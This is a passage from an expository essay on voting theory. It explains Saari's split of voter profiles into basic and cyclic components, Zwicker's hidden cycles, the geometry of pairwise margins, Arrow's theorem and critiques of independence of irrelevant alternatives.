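| Below −8/3 | Cycle: A beats C, C beats B, B beats A |

With γ = −5/3, Saari gets the profile (3, 5, 0, 3, 1, 6), which has 18 voters. B beats both A and C by 10–8, so B is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count ranks A first, with 22 points to B's 20 and C's 12. Since this profile has no reversal component, every other positional rule gives the same ranking. Without the cyclic component, A would have beaten B pairwise. Saari thinks the cyclic component should not count, so he concludes that the Condorcet winner is suspect in such cases.

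This can happen only when B is closer to A than to C (b > a − b). If B is closer to C, a moderate negative γ moves C ahead of B and leaves A in first place. For example, in the profile (5, 10, 1, 5, 0, 9), C beats B 16–14 although the Borda count puts C last.

### The symmetry behind the components

Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007), in *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory*, restated Saari's approach in algebraic terms. The symmetric group is the set of all ways to rearrange the names of the alternatives. Renaming the alternatives moves voters from one type to another. For example, swapping A and B turns an ABC voter into a BAC voter. Daugherty and colleagues looked for parts of the space of profiles that every renaming maps onto themselves and that contain no smaller such part.

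With three alternatives, the space splits into two lines and two planes. The neutral vector spans one line and the cyclic vector spans the other. *Voting on Cyclic Orders, Group Theory, and Ballots* (Crisman, Holleran and colleagues, 2022) describes the cyclic vector in terms of circular orders. If A, B and C sit around a table, the three rankings with a plus sign go around it in one direction, and the three with a minus sign go around it in the other. Any renaming of the alternatives either keeps the direction, which leaves the cyclic vector unchanged, or reverses it, which changes all the vector's signs.

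This explains why the cyclic component has no effect on positional rules. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the cyclic vector stays the same, so its scores must too, which is possible only if all three alternatives tie. For pairwise votes, the same argument requires only that the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A be equal, which allows a cycle. Daugherty and colleagues derive the general result from Schur's lemma, a standard theorem about maps that respect such a symmetry. A map of this kind between two of these smallest parts either matches them exactly or sends everything to zero. The space of scores for three alternatives has no part that matches the cyclic line, so positional rules send that line to zero.

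Renaming the candidates affects the two planes in the same way, so this symmetry alone doesn't determine how to divide the four-dimensional space they fill. Each positional rule depends on its own plane within that space, and Daugherty and colleagues prove that the planes of two essentially different rules share only the zero vector. Saari's basic component is the Borda count's plane, the one that also affects pairwise votes. The Borda count and its exact reverse are the only positional rules whose scores can be calculated from the pairwise tallies.

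Klamler (2010), in *Geometry of Voting*, notes that other coordinate systems for profiles are possible. Someone who started from plurality voting could reasonably choose a different plane as "basic", but the cyclic line would stay the same. Saari's measure of how strongly a profile tends towards a cycle therefore doesn't depend on his preference for the Borda count.

### More than three alternatives

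Saari extends the three-voter profile to any number of alternatives with what he calls a ranking wheel, the full set of rotations of one ranking. The wheel for ABCD contains ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Fred's election used half of the rankings in a six-candidate wheel.

In a wheel of n rankings, every alternative appears once in each place, so all positional rules produce a tie. Each alternative gets n − 1 votes to 1 against the next one around the wheel, n − 2 to 2 against the one after that, and so on. It therefore beats the alternatives less than halfway around the wheel and loses to those more than halfway around. In the wheel for ABCD, each alternative beats the next by 3–1, A ties with C, and B ties with D.

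*Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari, 2000) extends the analysis of pairwise votes to any number of alternatives, and Saari's companion paper of the same title covers positional rules. Much of the three-alternative analysis still holds. The margins split into a basic component, which is additively transitive, and a cyclic component, which comes from wheels. The Borda count depends only on the basic component. Wheels therefore account for every cycle and every difference between the pairwise and Borda rankings.

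But one number no longer describes the cyclic component. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, identify the parts of the profile space that pairwise votes use. Apart from the neutral part, their dimensions are:

| Alternatives | Pairwise margins | Basic dimensions | Cyclic dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
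| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| n | n(n − 1)/2 | n − 1 | (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 |

With four alternatives there are three independent cyclic coefficients, so the simple limits for γ no longer apply. A particular cycle appears exactly when the basic and cyclic margins for each of its links add up to a positive total.

Crisman and Orrison also use these parts to compare the Borda count with Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' ballots. Both belong to a family of rules that differ only in how much weight they give the cyclic component relative to the basic one. With n alternatives, that weight is zero for the Borda count and 1/(n + 1) for Kemeny's rule, which is one quarter when there are three alternatives.

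Wheels also affect positional rules once an alternative drops out. If D is removed from the wheel for ABCD, the four rankings become ABC, BCA, CAB and ABC, which is the three-alternative wheel plus an extra ABC voter. A came directly after D, so it takes over D's first place and now has two first places, while B and C have one each. The Borda count was tied before too, but now gives A 5 points, B 4 and C 3.

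This can change the winner of an election. Suppose two voters hold each ranking in the wheel for ABCD, and a ninth voter ranks the alternatives BACD. The wheel gives all four alternatives the same Borda score, so the ninth voter decides the outcome, and B wins with 15 points, against 14 for A, 13 for C and 12 for D. If D then withdraws, A wins with 11 points to B's 10. The plurality winner also changes from B to A. According to Saari, wheels are the only cause of such inconsistencies in the Borda count.

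Positional rules other than the Borda count can also break a complete tie when one alternative drops out. Saari gives the example of four voters with the rankings ABCD, BADC and the reverse of each. All pairwise votes and all four-way positional counts are tied. When D drops out, C has two first places and two last places, while A and B each have one first place, two second places and one last place. C wins under plurality voting, A and B tie for first if everyone votes for two alternatives, and only the Borda count still gives a three-way tie.

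## What do pairwise results look like as points in space?

Pairwise results depend on only two of a profile's four components, so many different profiles give the same margins. To study the results separately from the profiles, Saari treats the margins as the coordinates of a point. Cycles then occupy definite regions of space, and we can see how far into those regions the results of a group of consistent voters can lie.

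### The cube of pairwise results

With three alternatives, let x be the margin of A over B, y the margin of B over C, and z the margin of C over A, each divided by the number of voters. An x of 1 means everyone prefers A to B, 0 means the two tie, and −1 means everyone prefers B to A. The 42 voters in the earlier example have margins of 14, 14 and 2, so their point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/21).

Every possible result lies in a cube with eight corners. Saari and Merlin (2000), in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, point out that six of the corners are the results of unanimous electorates, while the other two would require every voter to have cyclic preferences:

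| Corner (x, y, z) | What every voter would prefer | Sum of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | ABC | 1 |
| (1, −1, −1) | ACB | −1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | CAB | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | CBA | −1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | BCA | 1 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | BAC | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | A to B, B to C, C to A | 3 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | B to A, C to B, A to C | −3 |

The pairwise votes form a cycle when all three coordinates are positive or all three are negative.

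A profile's point is the average of its voters' corners. The coordinates of each consistent voter's corner add up to 1 or −1, so those of the average add up to between −1 and 1. This excludes the parts of the cube around the two cyclic corners. Saari and Merlin note that every remaining point with rational coordinates is the result of some profile, so nothing else is excluded.

The remaining points form an octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, whose corners are the six unanimous results. The three-voter committee is at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the middle of the face nearest (1, 1, 1). No profile gives a point closer to that corner, so if the three majorities in a cycle are equal, each can be at most two-thirds of the voters. But the octahedron still contains points whose coordinates are all positive or all negative, which is why consistent voters can produce cycles.

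### A plane without cycles

The points whose coordinates add up to zero form a plane through the center of the cube. On this plane x + y = −z, and −z is the margin of A over C. In other words,

(A over B) + (B over C) = (A over C).

This is the additive transitivity we saw in the basic component, and it rules out cycles. Heights behave the same way. If A is 4 cm taller than B and B is 4 cm taller than C, then A is 8 cm taller than C.

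The line joining the two cyclic corners, which Saari and Merlin call the cyclic axis, crosses the plane at a right angle. Someone looking along this axis would see the cube as a hexagon, with the six rankings at its corners in the same order as around the representation triangle. Both cyclic corners would be in the middle, one behind the other.

We can split any point into a part on the plane and a part along the axis. Moving parallel to the axis changes all three coordinates by the same amount, so we need the amount t that makes the coordinates of (x − t, y − t, z − t) add up to zero. This is their average, t = (x + y + z)/3. For the 42 voters it is 5/21:

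| Part | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plane | 2/21 | 2/21 | −4/21 |
| Along the cyclic axis | 5/21 | 5/21 | 5/21 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/21 |

Multiplying by 42 gives the basic margins of 4, 4 and −8 and the cyclic margin of 10 that we found from the profile.

The axis meets the plane at a right angle, so the part on the plane is also the point of the plane nearest to the original result. This point gives the Borda ranking, which here is ABC. Kemeny's rule also replaces a cycle with a nearby consistent result, but Saari and Merlin show that it accepts any consistent result, on the plane or off it, and measures distance by adding up the changes in the coordinates.

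In Saari and Merlin's example, 6 voters rank the candidates ABC, 3 rank them BAC, 5 BCA and 5 CAB. A beats B 11–8, B beats C 14–5, and C beats A 10–9, so the point is (3/19, 9/19, 1/19). Kemeny's rule takes the shortest way out of the cycle by cancelling C's one-vote win over A, which leaves the ranking ABC. The Borda count instead moves the point to the plane by subtracting 13/57 from every coordinate. At the new point, (−4/57, 14/57, −10/57), B beats A and A beats C, so the Borda ranking is BAC. Both rules choose a "nearest" result, and Saari and Merlin accept that anyone who prefers one of them has to defend its definition of nearness.

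### How much of the octahedron is cyclic?

The cube has sides of length 2, so its volume is 8. At each cyclic corner we cut off a pyramid with three perpendicular edges of length 2, whose volume is 2³/6 = 4/3. Removing both pyramids leaves the octahedron, with a volume of 8 − 8/3 = 16/3.

The points in the octahedron with three positive coordinates form a smaller pyramid with its tip at the center of the cube. Its perpendicular edges have length 1, so its volume is 1/6. The opposite cycle has a region of the same size. Together they fill

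(1/3) ÷ (16/3) = 1/16

of the attainable volume.

The probability of a cycle also depends on how often each profile occurs, because equal volumes need not be equally likely. Only a unanimous electorate reaches a corner of the octahedron, whereas many different profiles lead to points near the center. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) calculates that if every profile is equally likely, the chance of a cycle in a large electorate is also 1/16. The two figures agree because, under that assumption, a point's likelihood depends only on what fraction of the way it lies from the center to the surface, and the cyclic regions take up the same share at every fraction. If each voter instead picks one of the six rankings at random, the chance is about 8.8%.

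### Margins as flows through a network

Each pair of alternatives needs its own coordinate, so adding alternatives adds dimensions. Four alternatives form six pairs, which give a six-dimensional cube with 64 corners, but only 24 of them correspond to rankings. With five alternatives, 120 of the 1,024 corners correspond to rankings. Saari and Merlin add that the consistent results' share of the attainable volume quickly approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows.

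The same split is easier to picture in an electrical circuit than in a six-dimensional cube. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, treats the alternatives as junctions, with a wire between each pair. If A beats B by 14 votes, a current of 14 units flows from A to B. According to Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, H. P. Young had already applied this idea to voting in 1974, as part of a proof about the Borda count.

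Any set of pairwise margins is the sum of two parts. The first is a combination of cycles, so each alternative's winning margins add up to the same total as its losing margins. The second comes from giving each alternative a score and taking the margin between two alternatives to be the difference between their scores, so these differences add up to zero around any loop.

To find the scores, add up each alternative's margins over all the others. The loops drop out of this total, because what they add at one wire they take away at another. Let b(A) be A's score, and choose the scores so that they add up to zero. With n alternatives, A's margins then add up to

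(b(A) − b(B)) + (b(A) − b(C)) + … = n × b(A),

so b(A) is the total of A's margins divided by n. This is the Borda count on a different scale. With v voters, A's usual Borda score is half of (n − 1)v + n × b(A), so the scores b rank the alternatives in the same order.

The smallest example of an inefficient result splits neatly in this way. Its three voters have the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. The margins add up to −1 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and −3 for D, and dividing by four gives scores of −1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and −3/4:

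| Result | Margin | From the scores | From the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| B over C | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| C over D | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| D over A | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| C over A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the scores alone, the ranking would be CBAD. A single loop through A, B, C and D reverses three of the results, the same three votes that took the committee from C to B, then to A, then to D. The loop also accounts for half of C's unanimous margin over D.

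Larger loops break up into triangles. The loop from A to B to C to D and back to A is the sum of two smaller ones, A to B to C to A and A to C to D to A, because their flows between A and C cancel. In the same way, we can build every loop from triangles that include A. There is one such triangle for each pair of the other alternatives, which is why the cyclic component has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions.

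### Hidden cycles

A loop flow can change the margins without producing a majority cycle. Zwicker calls this a "hidden" cycle, as opposed to an "overt" one. The differences in scores outweigh the loop flow on at least one link. If we removed those differences, a majority cycle would appear.

Even a single ranking has a cyclic component, as we saw with one ABC voter, so it contains a hidden cycle. This table splits the results of the three-voter committee one voter at a time:

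| Ranking | Voter's corner | Part on the plane | Part along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | (1, 1, −1) | (2/3, 2/3, −4/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| BCA | (−1, 1, 1) | (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| CAB | (1, −1, 1) | (2/3, −4/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Total | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Zwicker calls the part on the plane a mask, which in any one ranking is large enough to hide the cycle. When these three voters' rankings are combined, their masks cancel and their cycles reinforce one another. On this view, each voter already contributes a piece of the majority cycle, so the cycle does not arise only in groups.

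The part along the axis is there only because each voter has one vote on each pair, so an ABC voter can't give A a larger margin over C than over B. It doesn't mean that any voter has a cyclic preference.

In a group, a hidden cycle can decide who wins, as it did in the earlier 18-voter profile. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, gives an example with 33 voters, whom he divides into two groups:

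| Ranking | First group | Second group | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| ACB | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| BCA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| BAC | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first group, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 8, and A beats C by 12, which is the sum of the other two margins. The second group is a ranking wheel in which B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by 5. When the groups are combined, B beats A 17–16 and C 18–15, while A beats C 25–8. There is no cycle, and B is the Condorcet winner. But A wins in the first group and wins the Borda count among all 33 voters, with 41 points to B's 35 and C's 23.

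The margins can be divided into these two parts in only one way, but more than one division of the voters produces them. If one ACB voter and one BCA voter moved from the first group to the second, both groups' margins would stay the same. The hidden cycle is therefore a feature of the electorate's combined results, and we can't attribute it to particular voters.

Zwicker gives a quick test for whether three alternatives form a majority cycle. Zwicker defines the spin as the number of ABC, BCA and CAB voters minus the number of ACB, CBA and BAC voters. It is three times the cyclic share of each margin. Each alternative gains a point for every first place and loses a point for every last place, and S is the largest total, ignoring sign. If the size of the spin is at most 2S, there is no cycle, and if it is more than 4S, there must be one. Between these limits, we have to check the margins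 themselves.

For the 33 voters, the spin is −15 and S is 10, so the spin is within the lower limit of 20. For the 42 voters, the spin is 30 and S is 6, so the spin is above the upper limit of 24.

Hidden cycles also make some calculations harder. Suppose a hiring committee wants to sort applicants into three tiers so that the total margin of higher-tier applicants over lower-tier ones is as large as possible. Zwicker's 2018 paper shows that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even if the majority results form a consistent ranking, but the problem becomes easy if there is no loop flow at all. With only two tiers it is always easy, because a loop that goes down from the upper tier to the lower one has to come back up, and its contributions cancel.

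### Paired comparisons outside voting

The split also works for numbers other than vote margins. Saari's 2021 paper applies it to any comparison in which the figure for A against B is the negative of the figure for B against A. Differences in the monthly cost of internet plans contain no loops, because the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C always equals the difference between A and C. Results that combine several criteria may contain loops, even if each comparison is sound.

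Saari gives the example of the Pugh matrix, which engineers use to compare designs with a chosen base design. Suppose three criteria rank five designs ABCDE, BCDEA and CDEAB. If B is the base, only A does better on most criteria, so A looks best. But if A is the base, C, D and E all do better than A. Each comparison is correct, but the choice of base determines which part of the cycle the engineers see. Saari recommends ranking all five designs on every criterion and adding up their Borda points, which puts C first with 9 points and B second with 7.

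If the margins come only from scores, removing one alternative leaves the others in the same order. A loop can change that order. We have seen that removing D from the wheel for ABCD puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C in the Borda count, and Saari shows that this effect can reverse the order of all the remaining alternatives. Doubling the numbers in his example, so that they could be vote margins, gives scores of 6 for C, 4 for B, 2 for A and 0 for D, plus a loop of 24 that runs through A, B, C and D in that order. The Borda ranking is CBAD. Without D, A beats B by 22, B beats C by 22, and C beats A by 4. The margins then add up to 18 for A, 0 for B and −18 for C, so the Borda ranking becomes ABC.

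Statisticians use the split too. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) builds on Saari's work to separate linear from cyclic patterns in data, and uses the separation to choose between models.

The loops get in the way of a ranking in all these cases, but they are the useful part in other problems. In *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, Voting Theory, and the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, Saari (2022) considers the search for the shortest round trip that visits each of several places once. Suppose that walking from home to campus takes 30 minutes and walking back uphill takes 40. The average is 35, so the walk to campus is 5 minutes below average and the walk back is 5 above. These deviations have the same form as vote margins, so we can split them into scores and loops in the same way. The score part adds up to zero over a whole round trip, so only the loops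 affect how far the trip's length departs from the sum of the averages. To compare these departures, Saari removes the scores and keeps the loops, the reverse of what the Borda count does with votes.

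## Does voting on pairs discard the fact that each voter is consistent?

All the voters so far have had consistent rankings, but a majority vote between A and B doesn't depend on that. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could also vote on every pair. Saari thinks majority cycles arise because voting on pairs discards the fact that the voters are consistent. On his account, the cycle is a sensible answer for a different group, with inconsistent voters, that could have cast the same votes.

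### Five groups with the same totals

Suppose three people vote on three pairs, and we know only the totals: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. Saari works out who these people could be. If a "cyclic voter" is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there are five possibilities:

| Group | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| 2 | ABC | CBA | Cyclic |
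| 3 | BCA | ACB | Cyclic |
| 4 | CAB | BAC | Cyclic |
| 5 | Cyclic | Cyclic | Cyclic in the opposite direction |

His argument then has four premises:

1. Majority voting on pairs uses only the totals for each pair.
2. All five groups have the same totals, so they get the same result.
3. For groups 2 to 5, a cycle is the right result. In groups 2, 3 and 4, two voters hold opposite rankings and cancel, which leaves the cyclic voter to decide. In group 5, one cyclic opinion outvotes its opposite by 2–1.
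4. For group 1, the right result is a complete tie, because each alternative comes first once, second once and last once.

Saari concludes that the cycle is wrong for group 1. It gives weight to the beliefs of "potential (but non-existent) irrational voters".

The first two premises are correct, but the totals leave out the voters' names as well as separating the pairs. If the ballots carried names, anyone could put each person's three votes together and see whether they were consistent. In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, Saari accepts that this version of the argument needs anonymity, and he gives a longer one for rules that count some voters more than others.

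### Does failing to distinguish them make the result wrong?

The Borda count can't tell the five groups apart either, because Borda scores are sums of pairwise votes and each alternative scores 3 in every group. Saari points out that a cyclic voter couldn't fill in a Borda ballot, which requires a ranking. But such a voter's pairwise votes still add up to one point for each alternative, and Saari often calculates Borda scores by adding pairwise votes. By premise 3, the Borda count's tie is the wrong result for groups 2 to 5. That does no harm if those voters don't exist, but then the case against majority voting depends on premise 4, not on its failure to tell the groups apart.

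The same failure occurs even when Saari has no objection to the result. In his earlier example with 33 voters, the first group of 18 had no cyclic component. A beat B by 11–7, B beat C by 13–5, and A beat C by 15–3. The totals would be the same if the group had three cyclic voters, seven with the ranking BAC, five with ACB and three with ABC. With three alternatives, a consistent group's totals rule out cyclic voters only if everyone has the same first choice or everyone has the same last choice. Saari credits the consistent result in such cases to the profile and not to the voting rule. That may be right, but it means a rule can discard the fact that voters are consistent without giving a bad result.

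The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4. Saari defends the tie by the symmetry of the three rankings, but as we have seen, this symmetry also allows a cycle. It forces a tie only if the group must have a ranking, and a defender of majority voting need not accept that requirement. Two-thirds of the group do prefer A to B, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. The philosopher Mathias Risse has also challenged Saari on this point.

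A voting rule may also be designed to ignore information. A secret ballot leaves out names so that nobody can punish or reward a voter. The Borda count itself ignores the cyclic component. According to Stanford University's lecture slides *Preference Aggregation*, Arrow wrote in 1967 that requiring pairs to be compared separately was stricter than desirable, but had the practical benefit of sparing a group from gathering endless information about options it didn't have.

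Discarding information is an error only if the group needs it for its purpose. Saari makes a good case that a group needs it if it wants a ranking. A ranking has to be consistent across pairs, and voting on each pair separately doesn't ensure that. The voters' own consistency limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be, but not enough to prevent one. This argument against voting on pairs depends on the group wanting a ranking, and it leads directly to Arrow's theorem.

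### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group. In his framework both kinds of ranking may contain ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a transitive ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties. |
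| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y. |
| Nondictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the profile. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every voter ranks X and Y the same way in two profiles, the group also ranks X and Y the same way in both. |

Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters and at least three alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails only social ordering, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails only independence, and a rule that copies one person's ranking fails only nondictatorship.

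Independence is the least obvious of the five. Suppose three voters change their rankings from ABC, BCA and CAB to BAC, CAB and BCA, respectively. Each voter moves B but keeps A and C in the same order, so independence requires the group's ranking of A and C to stay the same too. Majority voting meets this requirement, since C beats A by 2–1 both times. The Borda count violates it, because A and C tie with 3 points each before the change, but C leads A by 3–2 afterward.

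### Saari's reading of the theorem

Saari thinks Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule is fair if it can be split into separate comparisons, one for each pair. Independence admits only rules of this kind. He compares pairwise votes to silos, branches of an organization that never share what they know. In his view, the common summary of the theorem, "no voting method is fair", blames voting in general for a fault in one kind of rule.

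Independence excludes plurality voting. A voter whose first choice is A gives A one point and B none. But if all we know is that the voter prefers A to B, we can't tell whether A is first or next to last, so we can't count the ballot. The same goes for the Borda count. Saari says that any rule that needs voters to have a ranking, or even just a first choice, fails the condition. He makes a similar argument about Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights.

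Saari compares Arrow's theorem to the problem of finding a number c such that b + c = a when only positive numbers are allowed. There is no solution when b is larger than a, and nobody finds this disturbing, because we have chosen the wrong set of numbers. Saari thinks Arrow similarly combined consistent voters with a condition designed for voters who can only compare pairs. The comparison explains how the conditions conflict, but not which one to give up. We could make the subtraction problem solvable by allowing negative numbers or by considering only cases where a is larger than b.

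Saari also proves that, on three-alternative profiles with no cyclic component, majority voting, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule all give transitive rankings, treat voters equally, and meet both weak Pareto and independence. This works because, without a cyclic component, the margin between A and B alone shows which of them has the higher Borda score. The Borda count is the only positional rule that meets all these conditions, since the reversal component still affects other positional rules.

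This restriction is demanding because it requires exactly as many voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB as with the other three, which is impossible if the number of voters is odd. Other restrictions also avoid Arrow's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which two members always share the same ranking, though not always the same two. Majority voting then produces their shared ranking and meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, as long as each member sometimes disagrees with both of the others. Every profile of this committee has a cyclic component, because three is odd. Saari attributes Arrow's theorem entirely to the cyclic component, but a small one is compatible with Arrow's other conditions.

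It also matters that the profiles start with no cyclic component. Removing the component from other profiles doesn't satisfy independence, because we need the margins for all the pairs to find it.

### Independence as a guard against spoilers

On the standard reading, independence is a reasonable thing to want, and the theorem reveals a real difficulty in combining preferences. The main practical argument is that independence keeps out spoilers, candidates who change which of two rivals wins by drawing votes away from one of them. The economist Maskin, in *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*, gives a simplified example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

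| Share of voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Cruz | Trump, Kasich, Cruz |
| 35% | Cruz, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Cruz |
| 25% | Kasich, Trump, Cruz | Kasich, Trump, Cruz |
| Plurality winner | Trump, with 40% | Kasich, with 60% |

In both profiles, 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to Trump. The profiles differ only in where the middle group ranks Cruz. When these voters put Cruz first, Kasich loses their votes and Trump wins. Trump also wins a runoff between the top two, because Kasich comes third and drops out, and Trump then beats Cruz 65–35. Independence rules out both methods.

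Independence is about voters changing their rankings, not about candidates joining or leaving a race. Arrow blurred this distinction when he illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote. But the two kinds of change are closely connected for plurality voting and the Borda count. If every voter ranks Cruz last, the other candidates finish in the same order as they would without him.

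The Borda count handles the example well, since Kasich wins in both profiles. But Maskin also shows how it violates independence. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank three candidates XZY, and the other 55 rank them YXZ. X wins with 145 points to Y's 110. If the first group changes its ranking to XYZ, Y wins with 155 points to X's 145, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. A supporter of the Borda count can reply that placing Z between X and Y suggests a stronger preference for X over Y. Maskin (2022), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, concludes that independence is stricter than necessary to prevent spoilers, and proposes a weaker condition.

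Critics also question the word "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection by Gerry Mackie with the US presidential election of 2000. Independence prevents the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush from depending on what voters think of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot. It also excludes their opinions of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. Iain McLean defends the condition because rules that violate it give voters opportunities to manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences.

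Another weakness of the spoiler argument is that no reasonable rule can prevent every spoiler when there is a majority cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the rule picks A. If B had not run, C would have beaten A, so B is a spoiler for C. The same problem arises if B or C wins, provided the rule follows the majority when only two candidates remain. Majority voting satisfies independence for each pair, but this does not make the choice of a winner independent of the other candidates. The spoiler argument therefore works well against plurality voting in Maskin's example, where Kasich is the Condorcet winner, but it is less help in choosing between rules when there is a cycle.

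### From Condorcet's cycle to Arrow's theorem

Most proofs of Arrow's theorem assume that the group always has a ranking and show that somebody must be a dictator. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, instead starts with any rule that has no dictator and finds a profile that makes it produce a cycle. This proof shows directly how the theorem generalizes Condorcet's paradox, as textbooks often say it does.

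D'Antoni writes each voter's preferences as a column of digits. Here 0 means that the voter prefers the alternative named first, and 1 means the opposite:

| Vote | ABC | BCA | CAB | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B against C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C against A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A column is consistent if it contains both a 0 and a 1. The other two columns, 000 and 111, are the cycles. Under independence, the result for each row depends only on that row. As Saari argues, the rule therefore disregards each voter's consistency, which is a property of the whole column.

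With this notation, we can prove the theorem for three alternatives without ties in a few steps. Suppose a rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto and never produces a cycle.

First, suppose the row for B against C is the opposite of the row for A against B, with every digit switched. Every column then contains a 0 and a 1, so the third row can be anything. If the third row is all 0s, its result is 0 by weak Pareto, so the first two results can't both be 0. Likewise, if it is all 1s, they can't both be 1. Opposite rows for these two votes therefore give opposite results. The same is true of any other two votes, so the rule must treat all three rows alike.

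Next, we start with a row of 1s, whose result is 1, and change the digits to 0 one voter at a time. The result must end at 0, so at some point one voter's change switches it from 1 to 0. We call this voter the pivot.

We can now build a profile whose first row is the row just after the pivot's change, which gives 0. The second row is the opposite of the row just before that change, which also gives 0. Every voter except the pivot has one 0 and one 1 in these rows, so their digits in the third row can be anything. The pivot has two 0s, so must have a 1 in the third. To avoid a cycle, the third result must also be 1, however the others vote. The result is therefore 1 whenever the pivot votes 1 and, since opposite rows give opposite results, 0 whenever the pivot votes 0, which makes the pivot a dictator.

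If the rule has no dictator, some third row has a 1 for the pivot but a result of 0, and the profile produces a cycle. With majority voting and three voters, the row 111 gives 1, 011 gives 1, and 001 gives 0, so the second voter is the pivot. The first two rows of the profile are 001 and 100, and the pivot loses the third vote if that row is 010. The columns then give the voters' rankings as CAB, ABC and BCA, which is Condorcet's three-voter profile.

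With more alternatives, the same argument applies to any three of them, and sets of three that share a pair must have the same dictator. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, add a third symbol for indifference so their proof covers ties. They also prove the stronger result that any rule meeting all the conditions except social ordering must, for some profile, produce a cycle through every alternative. No alternative is then in first place, whereas a cycle among only three could still leave another alternative there.

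These proofs support Saari's description of what independence does, but they also show that any method of comparing pairs separately, including weighted votes and vetoes, will produce cycles just as majority voting does, unless one voter always decides.

### Cycles and twisted surfaces

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) expresses the same result in terms of surfaces. It starts with a model by Yuliy Baryshnikov, which has a point for each of the six possible preferences between two alternatives, such as "A over B". Each ranking is a triangle that joins its three preferences, so ABC joins "A over B", "B over C" and "A over C". Rankings that differ by swapping two neighboring alternatives share an edge, so the six triangles form a closed band. The band has two borders, and the three points on each border are the preferences in one of the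 two cycles.

The next step depends on whether the cycles are contradictory. In rock-paper-scissors they aren't, since nobody expects rock to beat paper just because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. The two cycles are then different results, and adding a triangle for each closes the band into a sphere.

A group ranking has to be transitive, however. If A is above B, B above C and C above A, transitivity also puts A above C, C above B and B above A. Each cycle therefore implies the other, and Livson and colleagues treat them as a single contradictory object. They represent this by gluing the two cycles together, with a twist because the cycles run in opposite directions. If the cycles are only the borders of the band, the result is a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. If they are triangles, the result is the real projective plane. Both surfaces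 are non-orientable, which means that a clockwise arrow can slide around the surface and return pointing counterclockwise.

Livson and colleagues connect this with Arrow's theorem by building a surface from all the results that a rule can produce. The surface is the plain band if the results are always rankings, and the projective plane if they include a contradictory cycle. For rules that meet independence and weak Pareto, the surface is non-orientable exactly when there is no dictator. They call this a reformulation rather than an independent proof, because they rely on the earlier result that such a rule without a dictator must produce a cycle.

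## Should the cyclic component be removed, as the Borda count does?

The Borda count removes the cyclic component by adding up each alternative's pairwise votes. A loop gives each alternative extra votes against the next one and takes away the same number against the previous one, so the two changes cancel in the sum.

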